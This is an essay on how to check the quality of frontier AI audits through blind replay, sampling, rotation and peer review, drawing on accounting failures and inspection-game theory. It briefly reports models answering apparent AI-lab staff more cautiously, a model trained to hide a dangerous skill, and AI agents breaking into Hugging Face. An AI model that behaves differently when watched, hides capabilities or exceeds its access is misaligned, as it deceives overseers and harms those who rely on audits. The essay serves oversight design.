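# Auditing the AI auditors: blind replay, auditor rotation and peer cross-audit as checks on audit quality

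## What it means to audit an AI auditor

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company behind it, and ends in a conclusion for other people to rely on. The auditor is the outside person or organisation that does the examining and reports the conclusion; the term covers the specialist groups that call themselves third-party evaluators. The auditee is the company whose claims or systems the auditor checks. A meta-audit is any check on the auditor's work, in which somebody repeats the auditor's tests, inspects the auditor's files, or gives the auditor a case to which that person already knows the answer. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies. AI auditing has no counterpart. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal that staff of several evaluation groups helped to write, recommends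 that policymakers create one, an "auditor of auditors".

Under a voluntary White House accord, six large AI companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Three US states have also laid the groundwork for such audits (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI assessments, points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. The companies are therefore hiring before anyone has settled how to tell a good audit from a bad one.

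### What an audit consists of

An audit starts with the auditor and auditee agreeing which systems, claims and risks it will cover. The auditor will not find problems outside that scope. Desai describes a trap in which an evaluator accepts a narrow scope, tests competently and issues a favourable report, and customers take it as an endorsement of the whole system.

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and observe its outputs. White-box access extends to the model's parameters, training procedures and source code, as Diakopoulos explains in *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026). Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025. Some now have much more access. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, access like that of Anthropic's own employees, as the company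 announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Then the auditor runs evaluations. An evaluation is a test of an AI system that specifies a set of tasks, how to run them and how to score them. To evaluate hacking skill, an auditor might give the model forty break-in exercises inside a sealed test network, allow five attempts at each, and count the exercises it completes. Each of these settings is a choice, and an auditor who allowed one attempt instead of five could get a much lower score from the same model.

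Much of the rest of an audit consists of reading documents and interviewing people. To assess how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Some auditors consider the interviews more important. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." There can also be too much for any human team to read. When METR investigated how a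 swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, it faced about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It used AI for much of the analysis, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in API credits, according to Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026).

An audit ends with a conclusion. Where an evaluation produces a score, this conclusion is a judgement based on many scores together with documents, interviews and the auditee's own figures. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, described this distinction on the forum LessWrong and calls the two activities fact generation and evidence analysis. He thinks they need different skills and may belong in different organisations, and he finds it odd that *Frontier AI Auditing* combines them. The distinction matters for checking an auditor, because a second party can repeat a test and compare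 the scores, but can only form a second opinion on a judgement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators had read the company's private version of the report and agreed that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But they thought it plausible that an early-warning threshold had already been crossed, and re-running a test would not settle that disagreement.

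Suppose a developer hires an auditor, who runs 200 evaluations on the developer's newest model. Some test whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Others test whether its safeguards hold under attack or whether it deceives its operators. One lead auditor directs the work and is responsible for the conclusion. The auditor's files contain the tasks, transcripts and scores from all 200 evaluations. The public gets a report of a few pages, with the conclusion that the model meets the developer's safety standard.

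### Finding times reporting

How good is that audit? The usual starting point is a definition from financial accounting. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined audit quality as the joint probability, as the market assesses it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Carried over to AI, audit quality is the chance that the auditor finds a real problem, times the chance that the auditor reports it once found:

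Q = P(find) × P(report, given found)

How likely an auditor is to find a problem depends on its skill, effort and access. It is more likely to report the problem if it is independent, meaning that it has little to lose by giving bad news.

Audit quality depends on both the chance of finding a fault and the chance of reporting it. These chances multiply, so strength in one cannot make up for great weakness in the other. Suppose two auditors each examine 100 models that all have a serious fault. One is highly skilled but depends on the developer for next year's contract, while the other is less skilled but has nothing to fear from the developer.

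| | Skilled, dependent | Weaker, independent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the fault | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of reporting it once found | 40% | 90% |
| Audit quality | 36% | 54% |
| False passes in 100 faulty models | 64 | 46 |

A false pass is an audit conclusion that something meets the standard when it does not. The specialist finds 50% more faults than the independent auditor but still issues 18 more false passes. More skill would hardly help, because even a specialist who found every fault would report only 40% of them. If the specialist's chance of reporting a fault it had found rose from 40% to 60%, the two auditors would issue the same number of false passes.

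Suppose, with the same figures, that one model in five has a serious fault and that neither auditor ever raises a false alarm. A pass from the specialist should then lower a reader's estimate of the chance of a fault from 20% to about 14%, and a pass from the independent auditor should lower it to about 10%. A reader who knows the specialist's skill and assumes it reports honestly will put the chance at 2.4% after the specialist's pass, about a sixth of the correct figure.

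Accountants have not all settled on DeAngelo's definition. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, name it as one of the two most cited. The other, from DeFond and Zhang (2014), equates higher audit quality with "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality". Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, found little agreement on any definition and derived an "accuracy-centric" one from the stated purpose of an audit. DeAngelo's definition ignores false alarms, so an auditor who condemned every model would score 100%. Its advantage is that it divides audit quality into two factors, so we can ask which factor any proposed check would raise.

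In practice the factors are not fully separate. An auditor who doesn't want to upset a client can look less hard for problems, and a developer that narrows the scope or withholds access lowers the chance of finding them without pressuring anyone to keep quiet.

### Why the published report does not reveal quality

Most of the evidence is confidential. Anthropic says it does not publish everything that bears on safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions instead. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", though not as an insult, because the conclusion rests on facts that the reader never sees. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the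 evidence that the evaluators had found most informative for their conclusions about risk. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions took place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much was withheld, which is more than most audit reports tell them, but they still cannot examine it.

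Confidentiality also makes it harder for colleagues to check an audit. METR sorts its information into six levels, according to *How we protect confidential information* (2026). At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by codename. An outsider repeating the audit would need the same access, and the auditee decides who gets it.

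*Audit Cards* (2025), an analysis of published evaluation reports, found that most omitted the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest, even though this information isn't secret. Readers need it to guess whether the auditors would report the problems they found.

In most trades the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news risks losing future income, as critics said of Arthur Andersen and its client Enron. AI auditing is developing the same arrangement. When Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, it said that it would fund the work directly, but that the money ought to come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Removing the fee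 solves only part of the problem. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for its Anthropic assessment, but it relies on AI companies for access and for free use of their models, and a company can withdraw both. Friendship may also make auditors reluctant to report bad news. Chiodo worries about embedded auditors who get a badge and a desk and enjoy the Friday drinks, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls that arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's article.

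Even so, readers could learn which auditors to trust if bad audits came to light, but bad AI audits are hard to detect. An auditee will contest a false alarm at once, but nobody inside the engagement has a reason to contest a false pass, and the fault the audit missed may stay hidden until somebody misuses the model in a way that exposes it. By then the model has probably changed. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company updates its system, so the auditor can blame an update when a fault surfaces. An honest and careful auditor can also issue a false pass. In August 2026 researchers at the nonprofit Transluce reported that leading models responded differently depending on who the user appeared to be, and tended to give more cautious answers to apparent employees of AI labs. The effects were small on average, but they mean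 an auditor may see different behavior from what the public gets.

One way to check an auditor is a planted-fault test. The tester gives the auditor cases whose true answers the tester already knows, such as a model trained to hide a dangerous skill, and counts how often the auditor catches the fault. If the auditor knows it is a test, it has no client to offend, so the result measures only its ability to find faults, not its willingness to report them. To measure both, the tester has to disguise the test as ordinary paid work.

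### Four checks on the auditor

In a blind replay, a second party repeats part of an audit without knowing the first result. In the running case, the second party might take 20 of the 200 evaluations, rerun them from the auditor's instructions, and only then open the original scores. Ideally, neither the first auditor nor the developer knows which 20, so neither can tidy them up beforehand. Blind replay mainly checks finding, because it exposes tests that the auditor ran or scored badly. It also checks reporting when the auditor published a better score than the test produced. It does not catch tests that the auditor never thought to run. If none of the 200 evaluations covers sabotage, all 20 replays can match the original scores and the audit will still have missed it.

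The sampling rate is the share of an auditor's work selected for replay or inspection, 10% in this case. Under the proposal, outsiders set the rate and draw the sample, because an auditor or developer who controlled the choice could offer the 20 soundest evaluations or agree to replay only two. This check mainly affects reporting, since an auditor who knows that an outsider may reopen any of the 200 files has more to lose by slanting a result. It also gives a lazy auditor a reason to work harder, so it may help a little with finding problems too.

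Rotation limits how long an auditor can work with the same developer. Lead rotation replaces the lead auditor after a set number of years but allows the firm to stay, while firm rotation replaces the whole firm. Both are meant to make auditors more willing to report the problems they find. A lead auditor who will hand over the developer's file in two years has less reason to protect the relationship, and knows that a successor will soon read the 200 evaluations. But a new auditor may find fewer problems, because they have to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. This drawback could be serious in AI, where qualified people are scarce. Chiodo holds that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and firm rotation requires a second firm that can supply them.

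Peer cross-audit is the review of one auditor's work by another auditor in the same trade. It is good at finding problems, because a rival who tests similar models can see that the 200 evaluations leave out sabotage, which a replay cannot show. It is weaker at reporting them, because the firm under review may later review the reviewer. The alternative is public inspection, in which a body outside the trade, with legal powers, reviews the auditors' work. The PCAOB's inspectors are experienced former auditors who judge whether the audit team did its job. Aobdia, who has studied those inspections, points out that their findings about the auditor therefore do not depend on how good the client's accounts were to begin with. The same separation would matter in AI, where a careless auditor can look good for years because the developer it audits is careful.

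## How audit firms have failed

Bad audits usually come to light because a client collapses, a product injures people or an investigator opens the auditor's files. Case reports therefore cover only failures that somebody exposed. They can help anyone designing a check understand how auditors fail, but they can't give a failure rate, because nobody counts the bad audits that did no visible harm and good audits are rarely reported.

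Inspection results do not provide the missing rate either. According to *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the PCAOB's 2013 inspections examined 50 audits by KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, and found deficiencies in 23. But the PCAOB typically chooses which audits to inspect by confidential analysis, so these 50 may not be representative of KPMG's audits. A deficiency also means only that the auditor did too little work to support its opinion, and the client's accounts may still be correct.

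### When the client pays

Enron, a Houston energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debt in off-the-books partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, and Andersen's team had permanent offices in Enron's building. When the SEC began asking questions in October 2001, Andersen staff shredded Enron documents in bulk. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because the jury instructions were wrong, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 in response to the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, another Andersen client (Bloomberg Government, *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful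 Lessons Linger*, 2024). Shortly before that, another large firm had peer-reviewed Andersen and given it a clean report.

Enron's fees came to less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so the firm could have afforded to lose the client. But the partners in Houston, who decided what to challenge, had built their careers on the account. A lead auditor can therefore depend on a client even when the firm does not. Andersen also earned slightly more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it, which made the problem worse because a dispute over the accounts put both incomes at risk. It is impossible to tell from one case how much the money contributed, since nobody can observe the same audit with a smaller fee.

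The case of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner is more extreme, because many of the people checking the plane were Boeing employees. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, who act on its behalf. The MAX had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. It did so before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A House committee reported in 2020 that the Boeing employees acting for the FAA had conflicts of interest and that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from the agency. The software had also changed during certification. The *Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that Boeing's safety analysis described a system able to move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, while the version on the delivered planes could move it by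 2.5 degrees. Similarly, when AI developers update a model after its audit, the model in use differs from the one that was audited.

A client that pays for an audit may also control what the public learns about it. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, warn that a company can manipulate even a hired consultant's work if publication goes through the company. Their example is the conflicted reporting of an audit by the consulting company ORCAA for HireVue, which sells hiring software. In such a case, readers can get a false impression even if the auditor found and recorded the problem.

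### Evidence that the auditee controls

Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich, became insolvent in June 2020 after disclosing that €1.9 billion in cash and half of its revenue did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had given it unqualified opinions, meaning that EY had no reservations about the accounts, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023). The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that for three years EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a bank in Singapore directly whether it held the large sums that Wirecard claimed to have there.

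After press allegations of fraud, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG for a special audit, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify much of the company's revenue. KPMG knew what EY had concluded and what the newspapers alleged, so this was not a blind replay. The audit exposed the problem because KPMG asked for original evidence. If it had only checked EY's sums against the same screenshots, it would have reached the same conclusion as EY.

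Germany's audit watchdog, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duty in its audits of Wirecard for 2016, 2017 and 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from new audit work for companies "of public interest", but exempted contract renewals, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*. EY could therefore keep its existing clients, and it could challenge the decision in court, as The Independent noted. APAS also fined five current and former employees. The German government's reply to members of parliament, *Ermittlungen der APAS zu den Jahres- und Konzernabschlüssen der Wirecard AG*, quotes press reports that APAS sent Berlin prosecutors serious allegations against EY staff in 2020. APAS never formally decided whether EY had acted with intent or with negligence, The Irish Times reported. After an official investigation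 of nearly three years, the public record still does not show whether EY's auditors failed to find the fault or found it and did not report it, which in DeAngelo's terms is the difference between negligence and intent.

The courts have not given investors an answer either. In October 2026 Germany's highest civil court ruled that claims for damages against the auditor do not belong in the collective proceedings over Wirecard (Schebitz, *Wirecard*, 2026). The ruling confirmed a Munich decision of February 2025 that had dampened the hopes of thousands of shareholders, according to Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026). *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports that investors' lawyers welcomed the ruling because they can now resume suspended individual lawsuits. The threat of a lawsuit should in principle make auditors careful, but that threat is distant when claims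 are still undecided six years after the collapse.

TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, similarly failed to notice that PIP, a French breast implant manufacturer whose quality system it certified, was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. French health inspectors found it in 2010. A German patient who sued TÜV argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the substitution. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine implants or go through business records, but had to act on evidence that something was wrong. That year, the EU adopted new medical device rules that require certifiers to make some visits unannounced.

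An AI auditor who can reach a model only through the developer's interface has to trust the developer to provide the right model with its usual settings. So does anyone who reruns the auditor's tests through that interface. If the developer supplies a safer model both times, the rerun will reproduce the auditor's wrong scores.

### What the auditor never tested

An independent and honest auditor can still miss a problem by not testing for it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, regularly tests commercial face-recognition software, but for many years it did not measure how accuracy differed between demographic groups. It therefore missed that some people, among them Asian and African American people, were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Raji and colleagues count this as an audit failure and credit Gender Shades,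 an outside audit by the Algorithmic Justice League, with helping to change NIST's practice. NIST began measuring the differences in 2019.

NIST did not depend on fees from the software companies, and its tests could have been flawless within their scope. Replaying the tests would not have exposed the gap in what they covered, which people noticed only by asking a different question.

Companies can also exploit an audit's narrow scope. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, advertised its software as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a civil-liberties group's test method. Raji and colleagues point out that this left out the legal and ethical objections to how Clearview collected its face photographs.

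### Work that nobody did

Some auditors fake their work. BF Borgers was a US accounting firm whose audits and reviews went into the filings of 369 clients between January 2021 and June 2023. The SEC (2024) found that staff, on the instructions of the firm's owner, Benjamin Borgers, copied workpapers (the records of what auditors did) from earlier jobs, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The workpapers recorded planning meetings that never happened and approvals by Borgers and a second reviewer, neither of whom had reviewed the work. At least 75% of the clients' filings relied on audits or reviews that fell short of PCAOB standards.

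Without admitting or denying the findings, the firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, and both accepted a permanent suspension from SEC work. The case shows a weakness in checks that consist of reading files, because a Borgers file recorded a meeting, a partner's approval and a reviewer's approval, just as a good file would. A reader who compared it with last year's file might have noticed that only the dates differed, and anyone who asked a client about the planning meeting could have learned that there was none. An AI auditor could do the same thing by reusing the transcripts from a developer's previous model and changing the model's name. The transcripts would look genuine because they came from a real audit, but a rerun on the new model would probably give different scores.

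The certification of a garment factory in Karachi may be another example. In August 2012, the Italian certification company RINA certified the Ali Enterprises factory under SA8000, a labour standard that covers workplace safety, relying on a Pakistani subcontractor to inspect the building. Three weeks later, a fire killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. A Pakistani court later blamed arson, but the locked exits would have trapped workers whatever started the fire. Barred windows are easy to see, so either the inspectors did not look properly or they did not report what they saw. An unannounced second visit by a different inspector could have exposed the problem in an afternoon.

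### Knowing which files the inspector will open

The PCAOB keeps its list of audits to inspect secret until it notifies the firm. Senior people at KPMG obtained the list every year from 2015 to 2017. KPMG later admitted the facts, so the SEC order describes in unusual detail how a firm can defeat its inspector.

Inspectors had found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits, or 46%, up from 34% a year earlier, and improvement had become a priority for the firm. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB team that inspected it. Before he left the PCAOB, Sweet copied the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year, with the focus of each inspection and the criteria for choosing them. He testified that one of his new superiors told him to remember where his paycheck came from. KPMG's leaders used the list to prepare partners for the inspectors' questions. They also had Sweet share what he knew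 with a consultant whom KPMG was paying to predict which audits the PCAOB would inspect the next year. KPMG had locked nearly all the relevant workpapers by the time it got the list, and it seems that nobody changed any.

In 2016 KPMG got the inspection list early enough to revise its audit files. Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector who had just missed a promotion, phoned a friend who had moved to KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients. KPMG had already issued its audit reports on them, but professional standards allowed 45 days to assemble the final files. National office staff reviewed the files of seven banks on the list and suggested changes for the audit teams to make. To hide the purpose, one partner told the teams that the reviews were routine and covered all 35 banks in an internal quality programme.

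Inspectors had often criticised how KPMG audited banks' general allowances for bad loans, but they made no such comments in 2016. They rated two of the revised audits so good that the PCAOB wanted to learn from them. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other bank audits as replacements and found deficiencies in the work on loan allowances in six. The comparison is rough, because the numbers are small and the inspectors may have looked harder the second time. But if each of the seven revised audits had independently carried the same 60% risk of a deficiency, the chance of all seven being clean would have been about 1 in 600. The 2016 inspection had come to measure KPMG's skill at preparing files instead of the quality of its bank audits.

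The PCAOB learned of this from KPMG itself. In February 2017 Wada passed on a list of 47 companies whose audits were still in progress, which gave KPMG far more room to improve the files. "This is information that's too good not to use," said David Middendorf, the partner in charge of audit quality. Sweet then warned a partner that an inspection was coming, and the partner suspected that the firm had inside information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB.

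KPMG paid a $50 million penalty. The PCAOB fined the firm's former head of audit, Scott Marcello, $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved, which it said was its largest penalty on an individual in a settled case at the time (PCAOB, 2022). Bloomberg Government reports that six people were convicted of federal crimes and that courts later threw out all six convictions. King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023) explains that a ruling in another case undermined the prosecutors' argument that the confidential information was "property" under the fraud laws. A body that inspects AI auditors would need a law that explicitly protects its sampling plans.

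Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and audit roles. A one-year period would have made Sweet's 2015 list useless, but would not have stopped Wada, who was still at the PCAOB when he leaked. Locking the files before anyone drew the sample would have protected the 2016 inspections from both of them. KPMG now locks its electronic workpapers within two business days of issuing a report. In the running case, the auditor could deposit the transcripts and scores of all 200 evaluations with an outsider, who would only then choose the 20 to replay.

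According to the same order, KPMG auditors at every level, including lead partners, shared answers to the tests at the end of their training courses. Some lowered the pass mark by editing the web link to the test, and passed with fewer than 25% of the answers correct. Some of the shared answers were for training that the SEC had ordered after an earlier audit failure. Nobody used the firm's ethics hotline to report the sharing before KPMG investigated. EY paid $100 million in 2022 after its US auditors had also cheated, in their case on ethics exams. The cheating made the auditors' certificates poor evidence of competence, though it does not prove that they were bad auditors. Plans to accredit AI auditors will also rely on certificates.

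### What each check could have caught

Borgers would have been the easiest to catch because at least 75% of its filings were affected. A random sample of three would have included a bad one about 98% of the time, although the checker would have had to redo some of the work to detect it. The sampling rate hardly matters when an auditor fabricates most of its work, but it matters much more when the auditor slants only one evaluation out of 200, because a sample of 20 will miss that one nine times out of ten.

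Rotation is harder to judge. KPMG had no earlier opinions on Wirecard to defend, which may have made it readier to ask for proof. But it also had published allegations to follow up and instructions to investigate them, which an ordinary successor to EY would not have had. None of the four checks is a good remedy for auditors selling consulting to their audit clients. A ban is simpler, and since 2002 US law has barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

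A replay can miss incompetence if the second party repeats the first one's mistakes, for instance by reusing faulty evaluation code. A peer that uses its own methods is more likely to catch them. But peers would struggle to prevent a leak like the one at KPMG, which spread through friendships between inspectors and the people they inspected, because AI evaluation is such a small field that most reviewers will know the people they review.

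The ratings below are judgements drawn from these cases, not measured results.

| How the auditor fails | Blind replay | Outsiders set the sampling rate and draw the sample | Rotation | Peer cross-audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the client's fees (Andersen) | Catches slanted scores but not a softened conclusion | Deters slanting, because any file may be reopened | Helps, as future fees matter less | Weak, if the reviewer wants the same clients |
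| Sells consulting to the auditee (Andersen) | Same limits as for fees | Same deterrent as for fees | Only if the whole firm changes and its consulting ends too | Could spot the conflict but not remove it |
| Grows too familiar with the auditee (Andersen) | Catches slanted scores only | Some deterrent | Yes, this is its main purpose | Possibly, if the reviewer is a stranger to both |
| Draws the scope too narrowly (NIST) | No, the scores will match | No | Possibly, if the successor asks new questions | Yes, its best use |
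| Relies on evidence that the auditee controls (EY, TÜV Rheinland) | Only with fresh evidence from an independent source | No | Possibly | Yes, if the reviewer asks where the evidence came from |
| Records work that nobody did (BF Borgers) | Yes | Yes, if the checker redoes work and does not just read files | Possibly, at the handover | Only if the reviewer looks beyond the file |
| Alters documents later (KPMG) | Yes, if the checker holds the original scores | Only if the files are locked before the draw | No | No, the reviewer sees the improved file |
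| Lacks competence (the exam cheats) | Catches badly run tests but not poor judgement | Only by exposing more work to replay | No, the successor may know less | Yes, if the reviewer is more skilled |
| Games the inspection (KPMG) | Only if the selection stays secret | Fails if the list leaks | No | No, and friendships make leaks likelier |

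## What theory says about checking the checker

Enron's auditors in Houston had good reasons to keep their client happy. Economists model this kind of problem with three parties: an owner, a supervisor and an agent. The owner cannot see how well the agent works, so she hires the supervisor to check and report back. In AI auditing, the developer is the agent, the auditor is the supervisor, and the owner is whoever relies on the audit, such as a regulator or the public.

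### When the auditor and the developer can make a deal

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), an early version of a 1986 article, gives the example of a worker who makes parts and an engineer who tests a sample of them. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived. If the worker and the engineer cannot make secret deals, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed wage. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and the owner can reward or penalise the worker according to an honest report.

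If the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the engineer will always report as few faulty parts as possible, because each one left out of the report saves the worker money that the two can share. The owner then learns nothing from the report and gains nothing by hiring an engineer. Tirole expects most hidden rewards to take some form other than money. For an AI auditor, they might include early access to models or the prospect of another contract.

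The engineer becomes useless only because the owner never learns anything about the parts herself. If she later gets some evidence of their quality, she can tie the engineer's pay to it. AI audits are worse than Tirole's example in one respect, because the developer usually pays the auditor's official fee and so doesn't need to reward the auditor secretly.

A second auditor can give the owner her own evidence. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, considered a company with internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, and external auditors, who cost money but never collude. They showed that the owner may do best to send in the external auditors at random. They also found that harsh penalties have a drawback, because a manager who stands to lose more from a bad report will offer a larger bribe to avoid one. By the same logic, a law that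 bans models after a failed audit would make a false pass more valuable to developers.

But AI auditing lacks an external auditor who never colludes. Kofman and Lawarrée's later article, *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (1996), drops the assumption that such an auditor exists and makes both auditors equally corruptible. If the two work at the same time, the owner can punish the one who lied and reward the one who told the truth when their reports differ. Suppose a false pass is worth $1 million to the developer. The developer needs both auditors to lie, so it can offer each at most $500,000. If the reward and the punishment are both worth more than that, each auditor does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does.

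Two complete audits are expensive, so the owner may prefer to send a follow-up auditor only some of the time. Kofman and Lawarrée found that a heavier punishment may not make up for the lower chance of a second audit. If neither auditor knows who came first, both may take bribes however severe the punishment is, because an auditor who expects the other to lie doesn't expect to be caught. Always telling the follow-up auditor that the first auditor passed the developer doesn't help either, because the developer can offer a bribe that matches the reward for exposing the lie.

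Their solution is to tell the follow-up auditor only sometimes, without letting the developer know when. An auditor who knows that a colleague has already lied can collect the reward by telling the truth, and so would require a larger bribe than an uninformed auditor. If the owner sends a follow-up auditor half the time, and tells that auditor in half of those cases, Kofman and Lawarrée's formulas imply that a reward of $850,000 and a punishment equivalent to $2.2 million would make bribery unprofitable.

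This complicates the case for blind replay. Hiding the original scores keeps them from biasing the second measurement, but the person making it can still be offered a bribe. If an overseer replays only favourable results, that person and the developer can both infer that the first auditor's result was favourable. Hiding the replayer's identity, or the replay itself, from the developer would help, but this is difficult when the developer controls access to the model. The argument also depends on being able to prove which auditor lied, but two honest runs of an AI evaluation can give different scores.

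### How often to replay

An auditor may also do bad work out of laziness, without any bribe. Game theorists study this with the inspection game. The auditor decides whether to carry out an evaluation or skip it and make up a score. The overseer, meaning whoever checks the auditor, decides whether to replay it. Skipping saves the auditor s, and being caught costs F. A replay costs the overseer c, and catching a false score is worth b, the harm that it prevents. The payoffs for one evaluation are then:

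| | Overseer replays | Overseer does not replay |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor does the work | Auditor 0, overseer −c | Auditor 0, overseer 0 |
| Auditor skips the work | Auditor s − F, overseer −c | Auditor s, overseer −b |

Assume that F is larger than s, and b larger than c. If the overseer always replays, the auditor will do the work and the replays will waste money. If the overseer never replays, the auditor will skip the work and replays will become worthwhile again. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, and the only one here is for both to act at random. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives this result for a general inspection game, so it predicts some violations whatever the exact payoffs.

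We can find the two probabilities by asking when each side is indifferent. Let p be the chance of a replay and q the chance that the auditor skips. The auditor is indifferent when the saving equals the expected penalty, and the overseer is indifferent when the cost of a replay equals the harm it can be expected to prevent:

s = pF, so p = s/F

c = qb, so q = c/b

Suppose that skipping an evaluation saves the auditor $5,000 and being caught costs it $100,000, while a replay costs the overseer $6,000 and a catch is worth $60,000 to it. The overseer then replays 5% of evaluations and the auditor skips 10%. In the running case of 200 evaluations, this means that on average the auditor makes up 20 scores, and the overseer replays ten evaluations and catches one made-up score.

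If the penalty doubles, the overseer replays only 2.5% of evaluations and the auditor still skips 10%. Halving the cost of a replay halves the skipping. Bonuses can increase it. If the overseer must pay the auditor $6,000 each time a replay confirms honest work, replays become less attractive, and the share of skipped evaluations rises from 10% to 18%. In *Inducing Good Behaviour*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues found that bonuses did not make people work harder in laboratory inspection games between employers and workers. Employers and workers together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses, although the workers earned less than they did without fines.

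The overseer can do much better by announcing a replay rate in advance and sticking to it. At a rate of 6%, skipping an evaluation saves the auditor $5,000 but carries an expected penalty of $6,000, so a self-interested auditor does all the work. Von Stengel (2014) proves the general result in *Recursive Inspection Games*. The auditor is indifferent when the replay rate equals the saving from skipping divided by the penalty if caught (s/F, here 5%), and any higher rate deters skipping completely.

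If the overseer promises in advance to replay a fixed 6% of the 200 evaluations, it replays 12, at a cost of $72,000, and the auditor skips none. Without the promise, the overseer spends $60,000 on ten replays and misses 19 false scores, which do $1.14 million of harm. Game theorists call this kind of advance promise leadership. In *Inspection games*, a survey of the field, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) consider it a natural fit for inspections.

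But the promise is hard to keep. Once the auditor is doing all the work, every replay finds nothing and still costs $6,000, so an overseer who is free to cut the replay rate will be tempted to cut it. An auditor who expects the cut will start skipping work again. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) found that when nobody can commit to auditing, an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise may be completely useless, even if the penalties for fraud are very stiff.

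This is the main theoretical argument for letting outsiders fix the sampling rate. A developer that pays for the replays, or an audit firm that sells them, saves money when fewer are run. Outsiders can keep to the promised rate more easily if they have no share in the savings and receive the funding before the audit begins. A regulator that must ask for a new budget each year may be as tempted to cut replays as the developer is. Other people must also be able to check that the outsiders kept to the rate. Von Stengel suggests using a "roulette wheel" or another random device with verifiable odds.

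A fixed number of replays creates a further problem if the auditor can count them. Suppose an overseer has one inspection to use across four quarterly audits, and the auditor loses as much by being caught as it gains from one successful skip. By von Stengel's formula, the overseer should inspect with a probability of one in five in the first quarter, rising to one in four in the second and one in three in the third if the inspection is still unused. The auditor behaves until the inspection is used, then cheats in every remaining quarter. The chance that the inspection is used before the last quarter is 60%. In the running case, an overseer can avoid this problem by waiting until the auditor has locked all 200 files and then drawing all 20 replays at once.

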